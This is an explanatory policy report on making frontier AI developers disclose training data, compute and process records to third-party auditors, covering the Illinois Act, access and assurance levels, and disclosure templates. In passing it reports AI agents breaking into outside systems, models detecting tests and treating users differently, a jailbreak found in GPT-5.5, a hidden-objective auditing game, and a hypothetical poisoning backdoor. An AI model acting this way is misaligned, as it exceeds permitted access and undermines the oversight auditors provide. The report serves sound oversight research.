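# Requiring AI developers to disclose training data and compute to third-party auditors

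## What an AI audit is and what the auditor asks to see

An AI audit is an examination of an AI developer, or of one of its models, by an outside body that can see information the public cannot. According to the law firm Cooley, Illinois is the first US state to require annual audits of the companies that build the most powerful models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, covers "frontier" developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, and give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit.

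The only item the Act names among those materials is the unredacted versions of documents that the developer publishes. It mentions data and computing power only in its definitions, where they help determine which models it covers. So an auditor who wants to see a model's training data, or records of the computing used to train it, has to argue that the audit reasonably needs them, and the developer can argue that it doesn't. Which argument is stronger depends on what training involves and on the kind of audit.

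### Training and the records it leaves

A language model contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which determine its output for a given input. Training means adjusting them. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, through the model, which predicts each next fragment. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. Most of a model's general knowledge comes from this stage, including knowledge the developer doesn't want it to have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of how to carry out illegal activities.

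Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers written by people. Developers use it to make the model helpful and to suppress harmful abilities. The suppression can be shallow. Casper and colleagues cite work in which a few new examples brought the harmful abilities back.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, such as repairing software, without an example to copy. A human rater, another model or an automatic test scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general blamed this stage of training for incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. They argued that rewarding success and penalising failure leads models to take reckless measures to finish a task, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney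 General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). To test that explanation, an auditor would need the companies' records of what they rewarded.

Training data is all the material a model learns from at any of these stages, including web text, example answers, raters' judgments and the tasks the model practised on. People often use the phrase to mean only the pre-training text, which leaves out much of what shapes a finished model's behaviour.

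Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A chip that performed a million billion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 10,000 such chips would need nearly four months. The Illinois General Assembly counted the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications towards the total.

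An auditor checking that total needs the records behind it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by nearly fifty authors from universities, think tanks and testing organisations, lists the relevant ones: logs of how the company divided its computing power, records of each training run, the hardware configuration, and a reconciliation of the compute the company declared with the compute its systems logged.

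Process records are the documents, logs and decisions that show how people at the company trained, filtered, tested and approved a model. Brundage and colleagues list examples ranging from descriptions of the training procedure to approval emails, escalation threads and board minutes. An auditor can learn from a dataset that hateful or illegal material went into a model, but needs the process records to find out whether anybody at the company knew and what they did about it.

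### Showing it to the public, a regulator or an auditor

The public sees what a company has to publish. California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act, for instance, require a public summary of training data, but not the data itself. A regulator receives filings in confidence. An Illinois act requires large developers to send the state's emergency management agency a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and it exempts those summaries from freedom-of-information requests. A third-party auditor, which is independent of the developer, reads the underlying material under whatever security rules the developer imposes. The Illinois act lets the developer restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

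In Illinois, the private auditor, whom the developer chooses and pays, sees more than the state, which gets a redacted copy of the audit report. The word "transparency" can mislead because its meaning varies. Brundage and colleagues use it only for information that anyone can read, and point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also uses it for private disclosure to a regulator.

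A company's objection to disclosing its training data depends on who will read it. If it publishes a list of the sources in a training set, with the share that each contributes, competitors learn which material is worth buying, and copyright holders learn whether they may have a claim. A regulator has no rival model to build but can open an investigation, and Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement is barred from passing the list to a competitor or a claimant, but some risk remains. Brundage and colleagues mention that several developers may share one auditor, that privacy law limits who may look at some datasets, and that export controls may keep certain information from foreign nationals.

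A competitor could probably learn little about how to repeat the work from the total training compute alone, but a log of every run, including failures, would show which ideas worked and which to skip. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on the evidence that different kinds of access provide, makes the general point that, resource constraints aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

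### Evaluations, compliance audits and adequacy assessments

Suppose a company's safety framework (the document that sets out how it finds and limits severe risks) promises that before each release staff will test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, and that they will hold back any model that scores above a set limit. In an evaluation, outsiders run such tests on the model themselves. In a compliance audit, they check whether the company kept its promise, including whether staff tested the version they later released and what the company did once it had the score. In an adequacy assessment, they ask whether the test and the limit are good enough, so a company can fail this assessment even if it kept every promise.

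Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement of models or of the organisations that run them, and reserve "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as a training compute figure. Their "frontier AI audit" combines the two and relies on non-public information.

The Illinois audit checks compliance, and for that reason *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls it relatively modest. The paper adds that several published frameworks contain promises too vague to audit, along the lines of "we may also solicit external expert input". Calling the audit modest slightly understates the Act, which also requires a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. It is hard to assess controls in detail without forming some view of whether they work. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would go further. Fathom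 (2026), an advocacy group that has long supported independent verification of AI, says the bill sets a single standard, which is adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk.

The type of audit largely determines what an auditor can plausibly ask for. To check that staff ran a promised test, the auditor needs process records, and the developer could fairly object that the training data is irrelevant. An audit of whether safeguards are adequate can require the data itself. If the main safeguard is filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, the auditor can't judge the filter without looking at what it let through. A compliance auditor also needs to see that data if the developer's framework promises the filtering, so a developer with a more specific framework may well have to show more.

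### Levels of access

Auditors and researchers describe access with terms borrowed from software testing. As Casper and colleagues define them, black-box access lets the auditor only enter inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets the auditor fine-tune the model and inspect its weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes) and its gradients (which show how small changes to the weights or the input would alter the result). Grey-box access lies in between and might let the auditor see the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the model was developed and deployed, such as training data, source code, documentation, internal test results and deployment details. Casper and colleagues also count technical help from the developer's staff as outside-the-box access.

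Auditors may need access to staff more than documents. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Jacek Krywko interviews Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none.

According to Casper and colleagues, white-box and outside-the-box access permit different checks. An auditor with all of a model's weights still cannot examine the training data or method, and one with only the data and documents cannot test the model. Authors also disagree about whether white-box access includes training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes source code and the training procedure but notes that the training data is usually left out, while Brundage and colleagues include it.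 A statute that gave auditors "white-box access" would therefore leave unclear whether they could see the training data.

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends this access as the minimum any audit should include, because queries give evidence of how the actual system would behave in use. That argument looks weaker since August 2026, when the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that answers to people who seemed to be AI lab employees tended to be more cautious. The outputs an auditor sees may therefore differ from what other users get.

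Brundage and colleagues propose the most concrete scale for auditing training data and compute, with four AI Assurance Levels. At each higher level, the auditor relies less on trust.

| Level and duration | Training data | Compute | Process records and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a few weeks to a few months | The company's attestations about training | Mostly the company's word | Organisation chart, some documents on one system, interviews with key staff |
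| 2: months at least | Subsets of the data | Allocation records, samples of training logs | Safety documentation, decision records, interviews across several departments |
| 3: several years | The training data | Detailed accounts with cryptographic proof of origin | Any system, process or decision; all relevant staff |
| 4: continuous | Inspection of the data | Logs that expose tampering, across all infrastructure | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections |

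In January 2026, they judged that only level 1 was achievable immediately, at roughly $300,000 to $600,000 per audit, and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. They count the review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, among the first examples. For the most advanced developers, their near-term goal is level 2, which might cost $1 million or more. Even level 2 would miss a training run that the company never disclosed, because the auditor still works from samples and assumes they are representative. The Illinois Act does not specify a level. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for AI.

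### What applies in December 2026

No US state yet requires a frontier developer to admit an auditor. California's frontier law of September 2025 is in force, and New York enacted its own that December. Both require developers to publish safety frameworks, but the law firm Akerman finds that neither state has a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow them. Illinois has enacted an audit requirement that has not yet taken effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the start date for the state disclosure filing and the whistleblower rules, and January 1, 2028 for the framework and the audit. The federal FRONTIER Act is only a proposal. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on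 July 23, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator but creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On December 3 the White House said that the six had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they do, those auditors will start about a year before the Illinois audit requirement takes effect, with whatever access the companies agree to give them.

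## Why compel disclosure: the argument and the evidence

The case for a law that lets an auditor demand facts about training data, training compute and process, instead of relying on what the company agrees to show, has roughly five premises:

1. Some safety and legal claims turn on those facts.
2. Testing the finished model cannot establish them.
3. Developers do not show enough of them voluntarily.
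4. An auditor who sees them can judge them.
5. The gain outweighs the cost in secrecy, money and delay.

All five have to hold for the kind of information a law would cover. The case for disclosure might succeed for compute logs but fail for training text. Most published evidence concerns access to the model itself, so it bears only indirectly on whether a company should have to disclose how it trained the model.

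### Claims that turn on training

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify the slowdown, as Krywko reports. The evaluators would need to know which training runs a company has under way, how large they are, and whether it has disclosed all of them, and they can't learn this by questioning the current model.

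Claims about a finished model, such as its test scores, can also depend on its training data, though less obviously. If the questions in a test were in that data, the model may be recalling the answers, in which case the score overstates its ability. Brundage and colleagues list this problem, called contamination, among the weaknesses of current testing, and add that companies often decline to promise that they won't train on the questions evaluators put to their models. Legal claims can depend on training data too, since a copyright or privacy dispute may come down to whether the data included one book or one set of medical records.

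Many other claims have nothing to do with training. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the commentary, concludes that companies shouldn't decide whether their own models are safe to release. The episode is a good argument for giving testers time with the product that customers will use, but not for showing them the training data, because another round of testing would have shown whether the fix worked.

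A critic could go further and say that risk comes from what a model can do, so its training data and compute don't matter. Brundage and his co-authors partly agree, since they define frontier AI by performance and treat compute as a sometimes misleading proxy for it. But a law or a company's promise may still refer to compute, and then somebody has to check it. Testers can also test only the models they know about, so they could miss a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

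A more serious difficulty is that some companies' promises are too vague to audit. Brundage and colleagues would therefore also audit companies against outside standards, so that a company can't pass simply by promising little. But they concede that existing regulation contains few such standards and mostly just requires companies to have some kind of safety policy. Without a standard, even an auditor with full disclosure would have no basis for judging what a company disclosed.

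### What tests of a finished model can establish

Outside testing produces useful findings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that there is now pretty strong evidence that current systems are not pursuing a longer-term goal when they cheat at a task. He also says it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the settings tested. This is partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed they had recognised the person they were talking to, but that this is no longer visible in newer models.

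Testers can learn something about a model's training data without inside access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite work in which researchers extracted training data, including books, from models they could only query. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators put distinctive "canary" data in their test sets so that they can later tell whether a developer trained on the test.

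Both methods can prove that something was in the training data, but they can hardly ever prove that it wasn't. A model that recites a long passage word for word almost certainly trained on it, but a model that fails to recite the passage may have trained on it too. The claims an auditor most wants to check are usually about what a company left out or did not do, for example that it filtered out dangerous biology, kept private records out of the data, or ran no training beyond what it declared.

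The most direct experiment on the question is an auditing game from March 2025, which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The organisers trained a model to have a hidden objective and tested whether teams of investigators could find it. According to a summary by Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, but the team with only API access (the interface through which customers send text and get replies) did not.

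This supports the argument, but less strongly than it may seem. The successful investigators had the weights as well as the data, so the comparison can't show which made the difference, and that matters for a law about training data. The failure of one API team might also partly reflect that team's skill or luck. Finally, the organisers had hidden something for the teams to find, whereas an auditor at a real company has to decide when to stop looking for a flaw that may not exist.

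Goyal, Cen and Ho ran a larger set of experiments. In their title, "data" means the number of queries the auditor puts to the model, and "compute" means the size of the auditor's own analytical tool. Neither refers to the developer's training data or training compute, which the auditor doesn't see in any of the experiments.

The tool is a "probe", a small neural network trained to answer the audit question from whatever the auditor can see. The experimenters varied the number of queries (or, for language models, recorded exchanges), the size of the probe, and the depth of access. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. At the next level, it received the numerical scores or word probabilities behind the answer. At deeper levels, it received the model's hidden layers, the successive stages of its internal calculation, starting with those nearest the output.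 They trained and tested a probe 64 times for each combination.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The experimenters built 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the model's answers, so an auditor with enough answers can measure it.

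In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to detect these substitutions, this time across 1,500 small models. Success was measured as the probability that the probe would rate a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only the model's final prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05, so the average was only about 0.7 even with every layer. Beyond roughly 100 queries per model, more queries made no significant difference.

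The third task, detecting lies, used four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. In the training examples, a system prompt told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. Most of the benefit of access came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 3,000 recorded exchanges but no hidden layers scored 0.90. One with a single hidden layer and 100 exchanges scored 0.92, and one with the layer and 3,000 exchanges scored 0.98. The benefit varied by model. Full access added 0.21 for the Mistral model, where the reply text alone had given 0.78, and 0.08 for Gemma, where the text alone had given 0.91.

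The experimenters then tested the probes on kinds of lie that weren't in the training data. The average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one kind, in which a model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, scores were close to chance for two of the models, and more access made them worse. Goyal and colleagues think the probes probably overfitted to the lies they were trained on.

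A developer could cite the flat parts of these results to argue against a demand for full access, and an auditor could cite the chance-level score to argue that outputs alone are not enough. Each would be right about some audits. The paper recommends that rules specify the combination of access, queries and computing that each audit objective needs. It also suggests that the parties could trade, with a company that won't open its internals allowing more queries instead. This mostly doesn't work for facts about training, because no number of queries will show that a company ran its filter on all the data.

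Two of the three tasks used tiny models with five inputs each, far simpler than a commercial system. A different auditing method might do better with the same access, so the scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve. Goyal, Cen and Ho list training data and internal documents among the things a later study could vary in the same way. Until someone does that, the evidence on training data specifically is the auditing game and the logical point that outputs can't prove an absence.

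### What developers show voluntarily

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators "rarely — if ever" received training data, or even basic documents about how a company had trained and deployed a model. They observed that developers treat this information as important to their own confidence in their safeguards. Apart from testing through an API, the deepest access they knew of was some internal documents, the model's written reasoning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, private assurances from the company and one staff interview.

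The four assurance levels that they propose differ in the failures they would expose, as well as in how much the auditor sees.

| Level | What the audit could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | Sloppy safety work; favourable test results chosen selectively | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
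| 3 | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs, if the compute accounts are good enough | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or the hardware supply |
| 4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They guessed that level 2 would be feasible by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and agreeing on methods. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, though they called both dates uncertain. So a law that gave every auditor the full training data today would require a feature of level 3 before anyone has shown that a level 3 audit can work.

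Voluntary access has improved since. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would embed evaluators from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, with access that NPR describes as employee-like. OpenAI says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but under limits that OpenAI set. Employee-like access could well include training data. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic has said that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see, and it was still working out the details when it announced the arrangement.

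External testers are still short of time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine its Astra model before release and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but it got only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

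The companies have also tried to control what evaluators publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as October 5, though both had publicly endorsed editorial independence the month before. Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted three days later, when it told Reuters that evaluators it already knows decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

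Auditors' access to staff may be no more secure. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive company information, and according to CNBC (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees now have a reason to hesitate before talking to an auditor.

Voluntary access arrangements changed between October 5 and October 8, and they could change back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and he wants the law to determine both whether outside evaluation happens and how extensive it is. Opponents of a mandate can fairly reply that voluntary access has expanded within a few months, faster than legislation usually moves, and that a statute might lock in today's immature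 practices.

Customers and insurers, instead of regulators, could apply some of the pressure for audits. Underwriters Laboratories built a business on certifying products because buyers avoided goods without its mark. But Brundage and colleagues conclude from the history of product testing that getting every company to take part has often required regulation. They mention Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't prioritise selling its models and so has no customers who could insist on an audit. Voluntary audits also put careful companies at a disadvantage, since they pay for scrutiny that their rivals skip. That may help explain why OpenAI prefers a federal requirement and has told one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors that it supports the bill's provision for licensed auditors. Supporting a required assessment doesn't commit a company to disclosing its training data.

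### Whether auditors could judge what they saw

A law can give auditors a right to information much faster than anyone can train auditors to use it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI for specialist nonprofits and government institutes. Funding has grown since then. According to CNBC, METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, but still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August.

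An audit team needs enough people to cover a wide range of skills. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that it has to mirror the development team role for role. If nobody on the audit team has done a job, nobody can audit it. The people who have done these jobs mostly work for the companies under audit, used to work for them, or hold their shares. Brundage and his co-authors would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company, but would let recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, since a stricter rule might leave too few qualified people.

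Fears about leaks could further shrink the supply of evaluators. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but lose one of the main benefits Brundage and colleagues expect from auditing, which is that someone who has seen several companies can recognise unusually poor practice at one of them.

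Auditors who work inside a company may lose their independence. Chiodo imagines them joining the staff for Friday drinks and then finding it hard to criticise friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in the same article. But auditors who stay outside depend on the documents the company selects. A law could reduce the risk of capture by rotating the auditors or having someone other than the company choose them, though neither would remove it.

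Auditors could probably judge some kinds of information better than others. Compute and process records are fairly familiar to conventional auditors, who already reconcile accounts and trace who approved a decision. Training data is harder to judge, because nobody can read a whole pre-training dataset and no agreed standard defines an adequate filter. An auditor could still search the data for particular material, or run the company's filter on a sample and look at what got through. The claim that auditors can judge what they see is therefore stronger for a narrow question, such as whether a named test set was in the data, than for a general inspection.

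An auditor must also know whether the company has handed over everything, because a right to see "training records" achieves little if the company decides which records exist. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and they recommend either very deep access or an explicit statement that the audit doesn't cover deception.

### Cost, delay and false assurance

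Audit fees are small for the companies that most audit proposals cover. For a developer just over Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million level 2 audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue. Levels 3 and 4 might cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues, who made these estimates, describe them as very uncertain. The estimates seem to cover the audit engagement but not the developer's staff time, which may be the larger expense.

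Whether an audit delays a release depends on when it happens. An annual check of records need not hold up a release. An audit that had to finish before release would delay it by up to four weeks if it took the 20 business days in the AEF-1 standard, and developers outside the law's reach wouldn't have to wait. That is an argument for checking training facts on a regular schedule and keeping the period before release for tests of the model. Companies complain most about the risk to their secrets, which depends largely on whether the auditor reads the material on the company's premises or takes copies away.

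The size of the gain from disclosure is harder to estimate. By testing models before some releases, the US and British government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed. There is no comparable record for training data, partly because evaluators have hardly ever seen it, so advocates have to argue from other industries. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Two crashes killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests reported undue pressure from management.

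The strongest reason for caution comes from the same literature: a bad audit can do more harm than no audit, because people rely on it. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and Andersen ended up reviewing work it had helped design. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has a similar conflict. It also has a partnership with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and the two companies' press releases about the evaluation didn't mention the conflict, according to NPR. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the evaluation. It has said publicly that it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term, CNBC reports.

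Refusing payment makes an evaluator more independent, but not fully independent. METR took no money from OpenAI for its investigation, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who rely on AI companies for revenue will have an incentive to "start rubber-stamping stuff". He proposes government licensing, and Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act, which would introduce it.

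The usual safeguard in financial auditing is to limit the share of an audit firm's fees that comes from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier AI has enough companies for this to work. An audit firm with only frontier clients, all paying the same fee, would need seven of them to keep each below 15%, and only six companies signed the White House accord. Their alternatives include payment by insurers, a levy on the industry, and a fund run by a regulator. They wanted progress on this by the end of 2026, and said there was little evidence about which arrangement works best.

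A law could also make weak audits easier to recognise. Under existing auditing standards, an auditor who can't get the evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and his co-authors want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, and to state in the report what they couldn't see and how much assurance the work provides. Readers would then know when an auditor had been refused the training data and was not vouching for it. That would help even under a voluntary scheme, as long as the company couldn't redact the refusal.

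## Training data and training methods: how much detail can be asked for

A law can require developers to disclose anything from one vague paragraph about their training data to a copy of every file. More detail lets an auditor check more and makes a leak more damaging, though the two don't increase at the same rate. Six levels of detail cover most of what a law could require.

| Level | What the company hands over | What a leak would give away |
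|---|---|---|
| General summary | Types of data, rough size, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material | Almost nothing |
| List of sources | Names of datasets and websites | What the company thought worth having, and who might have a claim |
| Manifest | One row per dataset: version, origin, licence, dates, size before and after filtering | The proportions of the mix, which are much of the recipe |
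| Samples | Documents that the auditor picks at random | Some private or copyrighted documents |
| Right to search | Answers to the auditor's queries, run on the company's machines | The matches only |
| Whole corpus | A copy of all the data | Everything a rival needs to train on the same material |

An invented model, Heron, makes the levels easier to compare. Its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), in 20 billion documents. Datasets that anyone can download supplied 10 trillion tokens, and the company's own web crawler supplied 7 trillion. Other AI models wrote 2 trillion. Licensed books and news came to half a trillion, as did users' conversations. The data has five faults that the auditor doesn't know about:

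- One of the public datasets consists of 200,000 pirated books, or 20 billion tokens.
- The conversations include 100,000 from users who had opted out of training.
- The filter for dangerous biology missed 2,000 virology papers.
- Some web pages reproduce all 500 questions of a biology test that the company cites as evidence that Heron is safe.
- Somebody planted 300 web pages, written so that Heron will produce insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase.

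### A general summary: California's AB 2013

AB 2013, now section 3111 of the California Civil Code, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use. The developer must post documentation on its website, and post it again before each substantial modification. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, with twelve items:

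1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
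9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified them, and why
10. the period in which the developer collected the data
11. the dates on which the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The California Legislature's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning, so even a dataset that a developer uses only for tests counts as training data. The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or the operation of aircraft, and those built for national security and offered only to federal bodies.

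Six of the twelve items are yes-or-no questions, and Heron's developer could answer all six truthfully without revealing any of the five faults. The first item might expose the pirated books if the company had to name each dataset. But the statute doesn't specify how detailed a high-level summary must be, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, a commentary on xAI's lawsuit to block the law. No item covers dangerous material or test questions. Tyler Johnston criticises the law for this and for requiring less important facts, such as the dates of first use, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*

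OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted documents. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has fewer than 300 words and covers all the company's systems together. Anthropic's is longer and goes through the items one by one. Neither company identifies a specific dataset, according to *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin.

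| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Size | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Collection period | Since about 2018, continuing | Varies by model, with a reference to each model's card; other collection continuing |
| First use | 2021 | No date |
| How it gets public data | Not stated | A general-purpose web crawler |
| Copyrighted material | "May" be included | "May" be included |
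| Aggregate consumer information | "May" be included | "May" be included, to the extent that the web or acquired datasets contain it |

Anthropic's figure for the size of its training data is almost certainly too low. Johnston thinks it is wrong by four to six orders of magnitude, comparing it with the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for its Llama 3 model in 2024, about four orders of magnitude more than one billion. He also did not find the data collection period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest public model, although Anthropic's document had said it would be there. The sources in that document are essentially web pages and third parties, but he notes that Anthropic hired Tom Turvey in 2024 to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning. Johnston still thinks Anthropic's disclosure may be the best among its peers.

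Item 11 refers to dates for datasets, both in the plural, so OpenAI's single year of first use probably satisfies the item's wording no better than Anthropic's silence. Neither document would help an auditor much, except as a set of claims to test.

### A list of sources: the EU template

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. It covers training data from every stage, from pre-training to fine-tuning, but not documents that a finished model looks up while answering, unless the model learns from them.

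Suppose Heron's 10 trillion public tokens consist of 9 trillion from Common Crawl (a free archive of the web), 0.8 trillion from a collection of computer code, and 0.2 trillion from 40 smaller datasets. Suppose also that the company's crawler visited 2 million domains. The completed template would look roughly like this.

| Subject | What the template requires | Heron's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of text | One of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, over 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
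| Public datasets | The name of each one that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type | Two names, and a general description of the other 40 |
| Licensed data | Whether the company has licences, and for what type of content | Yes, text |
| Crawled pages | The crawler's name and behaviour, the period, and the top 10% of domains by volume | 200,000 domain names |
| User data | Whether the company used it, and from which products | Yes, the chatbot |
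| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models that wrote it, if on the market, and information about others | Two models |
| Filtering | A general description of how the company respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content | One paragraph |

The pirated books make up 0.2% of the public data, so the company doesn't have to name them. A newspaper could check whether its address is among the 200,000 listed domains, but wouldn't learn how many of its articles the crawler took. The other four faults don't appear. The Commission left out the exact mix of sources to protect trade secrets, and it requires the least detail about licensed data because the rights holders already know about it. It recommends, but doesn't require, that companies answer rights holders who ask about domains outside the list.

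The size bands are very broad. Maynard compared published summaries and found Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters all in the top band.

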